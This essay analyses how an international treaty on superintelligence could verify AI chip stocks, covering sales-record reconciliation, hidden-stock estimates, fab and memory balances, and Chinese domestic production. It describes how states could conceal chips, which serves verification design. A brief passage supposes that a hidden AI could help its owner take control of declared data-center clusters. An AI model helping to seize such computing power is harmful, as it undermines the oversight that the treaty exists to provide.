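MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has an appendix on ways to locate existing chips and bring them under monitoring. A first count would probably start with sales records, since chip designers and server makers know what they shipped and to whom. Much of the stock is easy to find this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch AI's data, attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 to the main US-headquartered cloud providers. The other 4 million would be harder to find. If the count found 95% of those, it would still miss 200,000 H100e, enough for 40 clusters of 5,000 H100s.

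Owners would then declare their chips, and the verifier would compare their lists with the sellers' lists. If nobody declares a chip that Nvidia sold, the chip's last known buyer would have to explain where it went.

Inspectors can test the declarations by sampling, but they should draw the sample from the sellers' records, not from the owner's own list. Suppose a state has hidden 3% of the chips it bought abroad, and inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is:

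1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The state may answer that the missing chip broke two years ago and went to a recycler. That will sometimes be true, and inspectors can rarely disprove it unless the recycler kept records. Sampling can therefore show that some of a state's chips are missing, but not where they are. Sampling also depends on a seller whose records the state cannot alter, so it works much better for imported chips than for chips made domestically.

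Finally, the verifier would reconcile the totals. Suppose factories made 20 million H100e, and owners declare 19.3 million and can prove they scrapped another 400,000. That leaves 300,000 unexplained. If the production total is uncertain by 2%, or 400,000 either way, the hidden stock could be anything from zero to 700,000. Complete serial numbers would remove most of that error. Without access to company records, Koopmanschap and Barten could not explain about a million chips from production figures.

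Comparing two governments' records of the same trade can also expose a gap. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs offices sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit, but a $3.2 billion gap is large. It points investigators to a route, but not to the building where any smuggled chips ended up.

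In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that no such verification system is "trustless", because the parties must still trust each other's baseline declarations of the chips they hold. The objection is too strong for imported chips, because the verifier can check those declarations independently against sales records. It is fair where the state being checked keeps the only records.

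### Estimates of the hidden stock

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

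A supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing capacity China could have at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Readers of the scenario quote its 80% interval as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's capacity. The median is about 1.5 million H100e. The estimate assumes that China starts a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

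Other figures for the same plan look inconsistent with this at first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the parties could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Friedman describes a plan to cover about 99%. One branch of the scenario gives the covert project only 500,000 H100e. The figures fit together fairly well when converted to the same units, using the 200 million H100e that the authors assume will exist worldwide at the start of 2029:

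| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement, low end | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Supplement, median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Remainder in Friedman's description | 1% | 2 million |
| Supplement, high end | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder in Alexander's post | 1.5% | 3 million |

The 98.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's range. The hidden 1.5% is twice the median of 1.5 million H100e, though the two figures are easy to confuse. The covert project in the scenario is a third of the median size but still within the range. The median does not allow for detection, so a project that had lost some of its chips to investigators could well be smaller.

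Reporting hidden chips as a share of the world's total can make the count sound more thorough than it is, because one country would be hiding them all. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators and the United States 14.3 million, so China would have about a quarter of the two countries' total. If China had a quarter of the 200 million H100e in 2029, the median hidden stock would be 3% of China's capacity, and the 1.5% of world capacity in Alexander's post would be 6% of China's. Chinese chips are less powerful on average, so China's share of capacity would probably be smaller and both percentages higher. Alexander writes at one point that the United States could be confident of monitoring 98.5% of China's chips, which is a much stronger claim than finding 98.5% of the world's.

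The range also depends on how fast the world's stock grows before the deal. The stock would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to get from 15.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later. The world would then add more than 110 million H100e in the last year, and China could reach the median by hiding 1.3% of that year's additions. An agreement signed earlier would start from a smaller total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which was about 4% of the world's stock and three times the 1.4% at the top of the supplement's range. Chinese companies might declare many of those chips under a treaty, but if they didn't, 1.4% would be far too low an estimate for a treaty signed at that time.

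MIRI's technical governance team separately guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under its own, stricter agreement, though the post giving this range includes the caveat that "nobody knows". The range covers chips hidden beforehand and ordinary graphics cards pooled for AI, and equals 0.05% to 2.5% of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022. The low end looks hard to reach because inspectors would have to find nearly all the smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate of those is 290,000 H100e.

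Neither estimate is based on a trial count of real chips. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

### How a hidden stock ages

Hidden chips break, and the owner cannot easily replace them. MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time for this reason but knows of no good estimate of how long it takes. The 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s give a rough upper limit. If every one had meant a dead chip, Meta would have been losing chips at this rate:

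(419 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 17% a year

The true rate was lower, because cables and software also fail and technicians can often repair a server. Another estimate from the debate over the scenario is that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If half fail in that time, about 13% are lost each year. Older chips may fail faster than new ones, so neither figure is enough to determine how many would survive a decade.

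Without spares, a covert project would lose more computing capacity to each failure. A declared data center can send a faulty chip back to its manufacturer, but a covert project's chip would have a serial number that inspectors are looking for, so the project would have to take parts from other servers. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs, and the failure of one shared component can stop all eight. A state could keep some chips switched off as spares, which would make the stock last longer but leave fewer chips computing.

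Meanwhile, the declared stock grows if the agreement allows it. The table starts with 1.5 million hidden H100e and 200 million declared, and assumes that 10% of the hidden chips fail each year. The last three columns give the hidden stock as a percentage of the declared stock. The last column assumes that declared chips also fail at 10% a year and nobody replaces them.

| Years | Hidden H100e | Declared stock grows 50% a year | Declared stock stays level | No new chips |
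|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500,000 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 1,215,000 | 0.27% | 0.61% | 0.75% |
| 5 | 886,000 | 0.06% | 0.44% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 523,000 | 0.005% | 0.26% | 0.75% |

With 50% growth, the hidden share falls 165-fold in ten years, almost entirely because of new declared chips rather than failures. If production stops everywhere, the share does not fall. A covert project might even become relatively stronger in that case, since an agreement strict enough to stop production would probably also restrict how declared chips are used.

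### Whether a small share is harmless

The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden stock of this size would take a long time to become dangerous. Computing capacity drives much of AI progress, and the scenario devotes about half of the world's 200 million H100e to AI research and development, 200 times as much as a covert project with 500,000 would have. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that even with the hidden 1.5%, a covert project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, and the decisive strategic advantage that would come with it.

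A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have more computing power than the largest AI data centers had in late 2025. At 40% utilization, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days, so it could train models that today's laws already treat as risky. The case for calling it harmless is that everyone else would be far ahead, which is true only while the declared projects keep advancing and the covert one does not find a way to do much more with the same chips.

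A covert project could get more out of hidden chips by using algorithms developed elsewhere. Plan A makes all AI research public, so such a project could read every new idea. To limit this risk, Plan A would have progress come mainly from additional declared chips, which a covert project cannot copy, and would hold back progress in algorithms. A critic in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that this would work, because researchers may still discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough. The critic would have the two governments restrict AI knowledge and station officials in each other's laboratories. But another participant points out that both governments would then know of any such algorithm, and each could secretly run it on hidden chips.

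How likely this is depends partly on whether new algorithms need large experiments. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. By that measure, chip controls would block only about a third of them. But a commenter on the scenario argues that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both could be right, since a technique invented on a few chips may bring most of its benefit in very large training runs. In that case, a covert project could invent or copy good ideas but would gain less from them than its rivals.

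MIRI's draft treaty would require developers to report their code for training runs above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques. This would stop a covert project from testing new algorithms at scale on declared hardware, but MIRI acknowledges that it would do little against a project with its own hidden chips. Even 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's guess, could perform 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes.

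Stopping AI development, as MIRI proposes, also removes the growing lead that Plan A relies on. A covert project could work slowly toward a fixed target instead of having to keep up with rivals who add chips every year. Hiding 100,000 chips might then give a state a large advantage over countries that had dismantled their AI industries, even though it would give little advantage over a fast-growing industry.

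Plan A's critics counter that a hidden AI would have more resources to exploit in a world full of data centers and robots. If it were smarter than any permitted system, it might help its owner take control of a few percent of the declared clusters, which would provide more computing power than the covert project ever had. Under a strict halt, it would first have to build up an industry, which other countries would probably notice. Both arguments are speculative. But a treaty that halts development cannot count on the hidden share of chips to shrink by itself, so it needs a low limit on the absolute number of hidden chips.

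Under a halt, governments would also know less and less about what a hidden stock of chips could do. MIRI discusses finding out through a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to as many chips as a covert project might have. MIRI takes no firm position on the idea, because the shadow project could itself create the danger the treaty exists to prevent. The supervisors would also have to decide how many chips to use, and the top of MIRI's range is 50 times the bottom.

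States might not try to hide chips. A government frightened enough to sign a strict agreement may be too frightened to build the forbidden system in secret, and it would risk sanctions or an attack on its data centers if it were caught. One participant in the debate puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70% if the leading powers had already dismantled their chip industries. According to the scenario, others would also very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e after it had started. These judgments matter because once a state has successfully hidden its chips, the chip record offers no further chance to catch it.

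The opposing argument is that fear of AI affects where governments set the limit more than whether they cheat. Each side could gain an advantage from a system slightly more powerful than the agreement allows, however low the limit is. Honor and openness might keep them from cheating, but a verifier can't measure either.

A state might also hide chips it has no plan to use, as insurance in case the other side cheats. Declaring them later would be hard, because the state would have to admit that its first declaration was false. Negotiators could allow corrections without penalty for, say, the first year. That would make a false first declaration less risky, but states might declare some of their hidden chips without anyone having to find them.

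## Counting chips at fabs and memory plants

Every unreported chip a factory makes adds to the hidden stock, so after the first count a verifier has to watch production. This is easiest at plants that admit inspectors or share their records. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could be working in fabs within a year, using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, but they leave the details of production tracking to later work. Those details matter because a large share of what a fab makes is faulty, and an owner can hide working chips by exaggerating the losses.

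### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The fab prints the same circuit on it dozens of times, and each copy is called a die. Machines test every die and record which ones work. The share that works is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts each good die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. A separate memory plant makes the stacks from thin memory dies. After a final test, the finished package goes to a server maker.

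A chip ships about ten weeks after its wafer is complete, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates production from public data. Packaging, assembly and final testing take up about eight of those weeks. Inspectors could count something at each step:

| Step | What inspectors can count | What they still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers started and finished | How many dies work |
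| Die testing | Dies that pass and fail | Whether the failed dies are really faulty |
| Memory stacking | HBM stacks that pass | Which chips the stacks go into |
| Packaging | Dies and stacks in, packages out | Whether the failed packages are really faulty |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers | Where the server goes next |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder of a chip is responsible if it disappears. It argues that random audits of companies along the chain, from fabs to data centers, would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that the audits would find some of them missing. This is plausible for chips that have a recorded holder, but a die that the fab has written off as faulty has none, so auditors would have to check the fab's losses as well as its sales.

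### Balancing wafers against memory

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 dies the size of an H100's, and reports a yield of 70%. If the true yield is 75%, it makes more working dies than it reports:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 reported

10,000 × 60 × 0.75 = 450,000 made

The fab then has 30,000 unreported working dies a month, or 360,000 a year. That is more than the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2025. An inspector who counted only wafers would miss them, because the fab reported every wafer.

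Outsiders cannot settle the question by estimating the yield themselves. Chipmakers keep yields secret, and Epoch AI's range for advanced processes is 50% to 85%, which would give this fab 300,000 to 510,000 good dies a month. The number of wafers is also uncertain. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's most advanced wafers was 13% higher than that of SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. Both differences are larger than the share of dies hidden in the example, which is only 7% of the reported output.

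Memory provides a second check. An H100-type chip uses five HBM stacks, so the reported dies need 2.1 million stacks a month and the hidden dies need another 150,000. A memory maker would have to leave the extra stacks out of its reports or sell them to a buyer who lied about their use. Hiding the dies therefore requires a false yield figure at the fab and a matching false figure for memory, and the memory usually comes from a different company in a different country. The hidden dies also need 30,000 places on a packaging line.

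This check works only if the verifier knows how much memory each chip contains. The same 2.1 million stacks would supply 525,000 chips with four stacks each. Inspectors can find out by reading the memory capacity of a sample of finished chips.

A false report of packaging failures is harder to catch, because when packaging fails, the plant discards the die and its memory together. Epoch AI puts the yield of the mature process at 95% to 99%. If the plant packages 420,000 chips a month at a true yield of 99% but reports 95%, it can hide 16,800 working chips a month, along with the 84,000 memory stacks inside them. The memory figures still balance, and only the packaging plant has to falsify its records.

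Inspectors therefore need to examine the rejects. At its reported yield, the fab in the example should have 180,000 faulty dies a month. If 30,000 of those actually work and are still in the reject bins, one in six rejects is good, and inspectors who retest 20 at random have a 97% chance of finding at least one working die.

If somebody has taken the good dies, the bins contain 150,000 dies instead of 180,000. A cheat could make up the difference with scrap from elsewhere, so inspectors would want marks that tie each die to its wafer. They would also have to agree on what "faulty" means, since chip designers routinely turn off the defective parts of a die and sell the die as a slower product.

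Most of the uncertainty about yield, unlike that in a plutonium balance, would disappear if inspectors could see the plant's test results, because the plant already tests each die. Timing is a more ordinary source of error. With ten weeks between wafer and shipment, the example has about 970,000 good dies in process, and a 3% error in counting them would be as large as one month's hidden output. The wafer and memory records also differ in timing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes Nvidia Blackwell chips that had used logic wafers but no HBM or packaging by the end of September 2025. A month's discrepancy might therefore be innocent, but a fab that hid the same output every month for a year would have to account for 360,000 dies, more than a third of the number in process.

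Finished chips can also go unsold for a long time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A verifier who compared production with sales would have counted all of them as missing until someone checked the warehouse.

### HBM, packaging and lithography

The processor dies in AI chips come from the same fabs as the processors in phones and laptops. In 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers for AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The same four companies used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. An inspector who counts wafers therefore has to work out which ones are for AI, while one who counts HBM stacks can count nearly all of them as being for AI.

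Three companies make almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures from Counterpoint Research (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Because shares can change this quickly, a verifier would need access to all three companies. Otherwise, a buyer could shift its orders to the one that was not reporting.

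Using public data, a crude version of the memory balance has already detected a real stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not match 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four big American designers. Chinese companies were reportedly buying all the HBM they could before US export controls took effect at the end of December. The unmatched share fell to 15% in the next quarter. This share also includes memory for smaller chip designers, unsold stock and errors, so the balance could show that much of the memory was going elsewhere, but not how many chips it would end up in.

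Packaging is probably the best single place to count because the dies and the memory are joined there. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but industry analysts put it at 65,000 to 75,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. If each wafer holds about 30 chips (an assumption for illustration), the 30,000 hidden dies in the example would need 1,000 wafers a month. Those wafers would be hard to miss in a plant's own log, even though they could easily go unnoticed in an estimate of TSMC's total.

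Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Counting them gives an upper limit on how many advanced wafers the world can produce, but does not show what is on the wafers. The limit also leaves out Chinese fabs that make AI chips with older lithography machines. The main advantage of counting EUV machines is early warning, since a new fab needs them long before it ships a chip. Each machine is about as big as a bus, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that drones from several countries could follow one in transit.

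### What the memory shortage shows

HBM makers had effectively sold out their production by May 2026, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Big customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

In January 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were asking buyers to name their end customers and disclose order volumes, to stop them hoarding scarce memory (TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026)). The companies were also asking whether the demand was real, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes large buyers moving from one-off purchases to long-term supply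 agreements. These agreements leave a more orderly record of who is supposed to receive what. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), a quarterly report sold commercially, lists each supplier's HBM output and its capacity for making the vertical connections that run through a stack.

Companies already collect such data, which weakens the complaint that a treaty would impose an unprecedented burden. It does less to show that they would catch a cheat. The memory makers question their customers in order to ration supply, so they would have less reason to do so in a glut, and a customer can lie. Nobody in this arrangement checks the memory makers' own production figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry that would check such figures through surprise audits, comparing fab output logs against customs papers and the records of large buyers.

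### The production article in MIRI's draft treaty

Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, would have the treaty's technical body monitor chip production. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processor dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until each new chip was in a declared facility. AI chip production would have to stop wherever monitoring was not feasible.

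The article restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another if the technical body tracked the sale. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous consent from the treaty's council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. MIRI's reason is that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country that had left the agreement. The council could also cap annual production to prevent anyone from building up a reserve for a breakout. Members would normally not sell chips or equipment to non-members.

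Article VI leaves the methods for counting to an annex that negotiators would have to write. MIRI has suggested elsewhere that inspectors could install video cameras and make spot checks, counting components at different stages to see whether the numbers match and whether the plant has disposed of defective parts properly.

A separate article on disposal counts broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and bans salvaging their parts without permission. This would do much to prevent the falsely reported packaging failures described above, because a plant could not write off 16,800 chips without presenting them. The rule may not cover a bare die that fails its first test, because the draft also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

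Mauricio Baker had already listed methods that could go into such an annex, in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply could log how much the machines produce. Inspectors could compare a fab's purchases of materials with its reported output, and compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms. They could also watch rejected chips being destroyed, or require the fab to store them until they were obsolete, which could take a long time under a freeze on AI development.

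Baker also suggests permanent monitoring at the factory gates, and MIRI cites a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry one of the missiles as it left a designated plant. Chips are much harder to stop at a gate, because a month's hidden output in the example, 30,000 bare dies stacked flat, would take up about 20 liters, less than a suitcase. Gate checks would work better at server factories, where the same dies would fill 3,750 servers of eight chips each. At a fab, inspectors would have to rely more on comparing counts between steps.

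If counting failed, the parties could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the worst case and consider it feasible because there are so few plants. A shutdown would also be easier to verify than a count, since satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab has stopped running, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes. But shutting an advanced fab would also stop production of the phone and laptop processors that make up most of its output. MIRI would let that production continue, though inspectors would then still have to visit to confirm that the fab was not making AI chips.

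### Secrecy and changing designs

Chipmakers would object that yields are trade secrets, because they reveal costs and show rivals how well a process works. Inspectors who know how many dies a fab tested and how many passed can calculate the yield, so any complete accounting of dies reveals it to them. Scher and Thiergart suggest handling a similar problem, the inspection of chip designs, with small teams of experts from each country working under strict information security. Baker and colleagues point out that a record of who owns which chips is less sensitive than a record of what the chips compute, and that technology for confidential checking could protect both.

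Production records could have the same protection. A computer that both sides trusted could hold the figures and report only whether they balanced, which would hide the yield from rivals. Inspectors would still have to go inside the plant to check the rejects, because the plant could enter false figures.

It is harder to say which inspectors would be allowed into the plants. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims, and a US-China treaty would give both countries a reason to send inspectors there. In its draft, MIRI notes that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the NPT, and hopes for a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan might well accept international inspectors but refuse Chinese ones, and China would then have to decide whether to trust the international inspectors'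 count.

Yields also change, which can make false yield reports harder to detect. A new process usually starts with many failures and improves. The more complex packaging that TSMC introduced for Blackwell chips had low yields at first, until a design change largely fixed the problem in late 2024. During such a period, inspectors could not tell from past performance whether a poor yield was genuine. They could still count and retest the rejects, and it would make sense to do so most often when a process was new.

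The memory balance would miss a chip without HBM. The American company Groq already makes chips that keep their data in memory on the processor itself, though they are for running models, not training them. MIRI concedes that the features that now identify an AI chip will change. If designers abandoned HBM, inspectors would have to rely on processor wafers and sort the AI chips from everything else. So far the industry has moved toward more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, against 141 in the H200, and Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025. A state that gave up HBM to avoid the count would probably train its models more slowly.

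The companies that make HBM also make ordinary memory, in far greater quantities, and could report HBM as ordinary memory. Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by counting at the stacking stage, which most ordinary memory never reaches. A smaller amount of HBM goes into scientific computers and network equipment. Buyers of HBM for those uses would have to show where it went, or the verifier would have to treat it as possibly used in AI chips.

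## Chips made at home outside any tracking regime

Inspectors can compare wafers with memory only if chipmakers let them in or share their records. A state that makes its own AI chips can refuse, and outsiders then have to estimate its production. China is the main example because it has its own chip designers, fabs and memory makers, and no foreign auditor counts what they make.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100e of their own AI chips, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the total, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers for the rest. ChinaTalk is more confident in this figure than in its smuggling estimate because many of the numbers come from company reports. But those reports cover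 what companies sell, so they would leave out chips that went straight from a fab to a government's secret project.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, even for past years. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to make 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and rejected a reported figure of 200,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. Particle News mentions a report that total output in 2026 might be closer to 1 million. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expected shipments.

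| Source | Year | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Figure rejected by Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs |
| Report cited by Particle News | 2026 | About 1 million |
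| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

The gap between these estimates is the error in a verifier's accounting. The two figures for 910Cs in 2025 differ by about 350,000 chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of 0.77 H100e per chip, that is 270,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's lowest estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Memory supply accounts for most of the disagreement about 2026. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can make far more processor dies than Huawei can get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

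Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is similar, at 240,000. Its total of 1.5 million is much higher because it also includes 750,000 chips that use slower memory like that in phones, 430,000 that use foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 that use HBM smuggled in during 2026. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Other Chinese companies would add to this. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

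The foreign stockpile shows how errors build up in such estimates. Patel and colleagues report that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, over half of them from Samsung in the last month before the US controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that each stack held 16 gigabytes (GB) and that 80% went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei's production through 2025 would have used, including chips spoiled in packaging:

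13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB received

166 million − 122 million = about 45 million GB left

The remainder is enough for about 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses. This assumes Huawei's share was 80%, but nobody outside China seems to know the share to within ten percentage points. At 70%, the stockpile would be enough for only 150,000, and at 90%, for 410,000.

It is also unclear who makes Huawei's newest memory. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. That is hard to reconcile with 240,000 chips using Chinese HBM, unless "in volume" means more than those chips would need. A verifier who wanted to check Huawei's chip output against memory production would first have to find out which plant makes the memory.

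### What outsiders can see

A chipmaker's equipment imports give a rough idea of how much it could produce. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But some buyers stockpile machines or take them apart to copy them, so spending in one year may not lead to production in the next.

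Satellite images can show a fab under construction and what is next to it. Patel and colleagues used them to identify a plant that is free to import most foreign equipment and is across the street from one under US restrictions. They also describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an overhead track for carrying wafers. One fab is on the US trade blacklist, while the other is allowed to import tools for older kinds of chip. An analyst can see the bridge in satellite images but can't see what is moved across it.

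Even an exact count of wafers would leave the yield, the share of dies that work, uncertain. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls steeply with size. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The two dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 measure about 400 mm² each. By the same formula, 35% of them would work if the phone processor's yield were 70%, and 52% if it were 80%. An analyst who assumed 80% when the true figure was 70% would therefore overestimate the number of working Ascend dies by about half. Chipmakers also sell some partly faulty dies, which makes the estimate even less certain.

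Production at SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about three at TSMC. At a steady 1.5 million chips a year, about 1 million would be in production at any time. A state could leave many of these out of a first count even if it declared every finished chip.

Procurement documents reveal some buyers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Such documents can show which chips a unit wanted, but a military is unlikely to publish them for a project it wants to keep secret.

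Analysts can also buy a chip and open it. A teardown shows who made the dies and the memory, which no satellite can do, but it doesn't show how many such chips exist.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's purchases from TSMC are a good test of these methods because outsiders eventually learned a great deal about them. US export controls barred TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the ban in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through a company called Sophgo. Particle News reports that TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after someone identified a diverted die. TechInsights later took apart a 910C and found TSMC dies in it too, alongside memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

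Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala described the route publicly on 28 October 2024. By the time the public knew about the purchases, they had gone on for up to ten months if they began that January, and longer if they began earlier.

Outsiders took longer to learn how large the purchases were. The October 2024 report called them "relatively low volume" compared with SMIC's production of Huawei's 910B chip. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated the total at more than 2.9 million dies and concluded that Huawei would have made far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025 without them.

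The 910B contains one processor die and the 910C contains two. ChinaTalk's count of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs therefore requires 1.9 million dies, and TSMC could have supplied all of them. SMIC certainly made some, and some of TSMC's dies will have failed in packaging or gone into storage. But much of the computing power that ChinaTalk classes as "homegrown" came from dies TSMC made in Taiwan, and analysts watching SMIC could easily have credited it with chips it never made.

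TSMC must have known how many wafers it shipped, but it apparently did not know who would end up with them, so an audit of its output alone would have found nothing wrong. Analysts could do the teardowns only because Huawei's chips reached the market. They could not examine chips that a covert project kept for itself.

### Known plants and secret plants

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* distinguishes three ways to make chips secretly: underreporting the output of declared machines, running undeclared machines in a declared fab, and building an undeclared fab. China's main plants are known, although shell companies obscure who owns some of them. Outsiders don't know how many chips the plants make or for whom.

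A state with a large chip industry could hide a lot of production in a known plant. Suppose it wants 100,000 H100e a year, using Ascend 950s with about half the computing power of an H100. It needs 200,000 chips, or 400,000 dies. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, and at a 35% yield about 50 of them work:

400,000 ÷ 50 = 8,000 wafers a year, or about 670 a month

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The secret chips would take up 1.5% of that, far too little for an outsider to detect.

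The chips would be much easier to notice in the memory supply. The version of the 950 with HBM has four stacks, so 200,000 chips need 800,000 stacks, or 40% of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. Analysts might see that other Chinese chip companies were short of memory. This clue will weaken as CXMT expands, and it disappears if the state uses the version without HBM.

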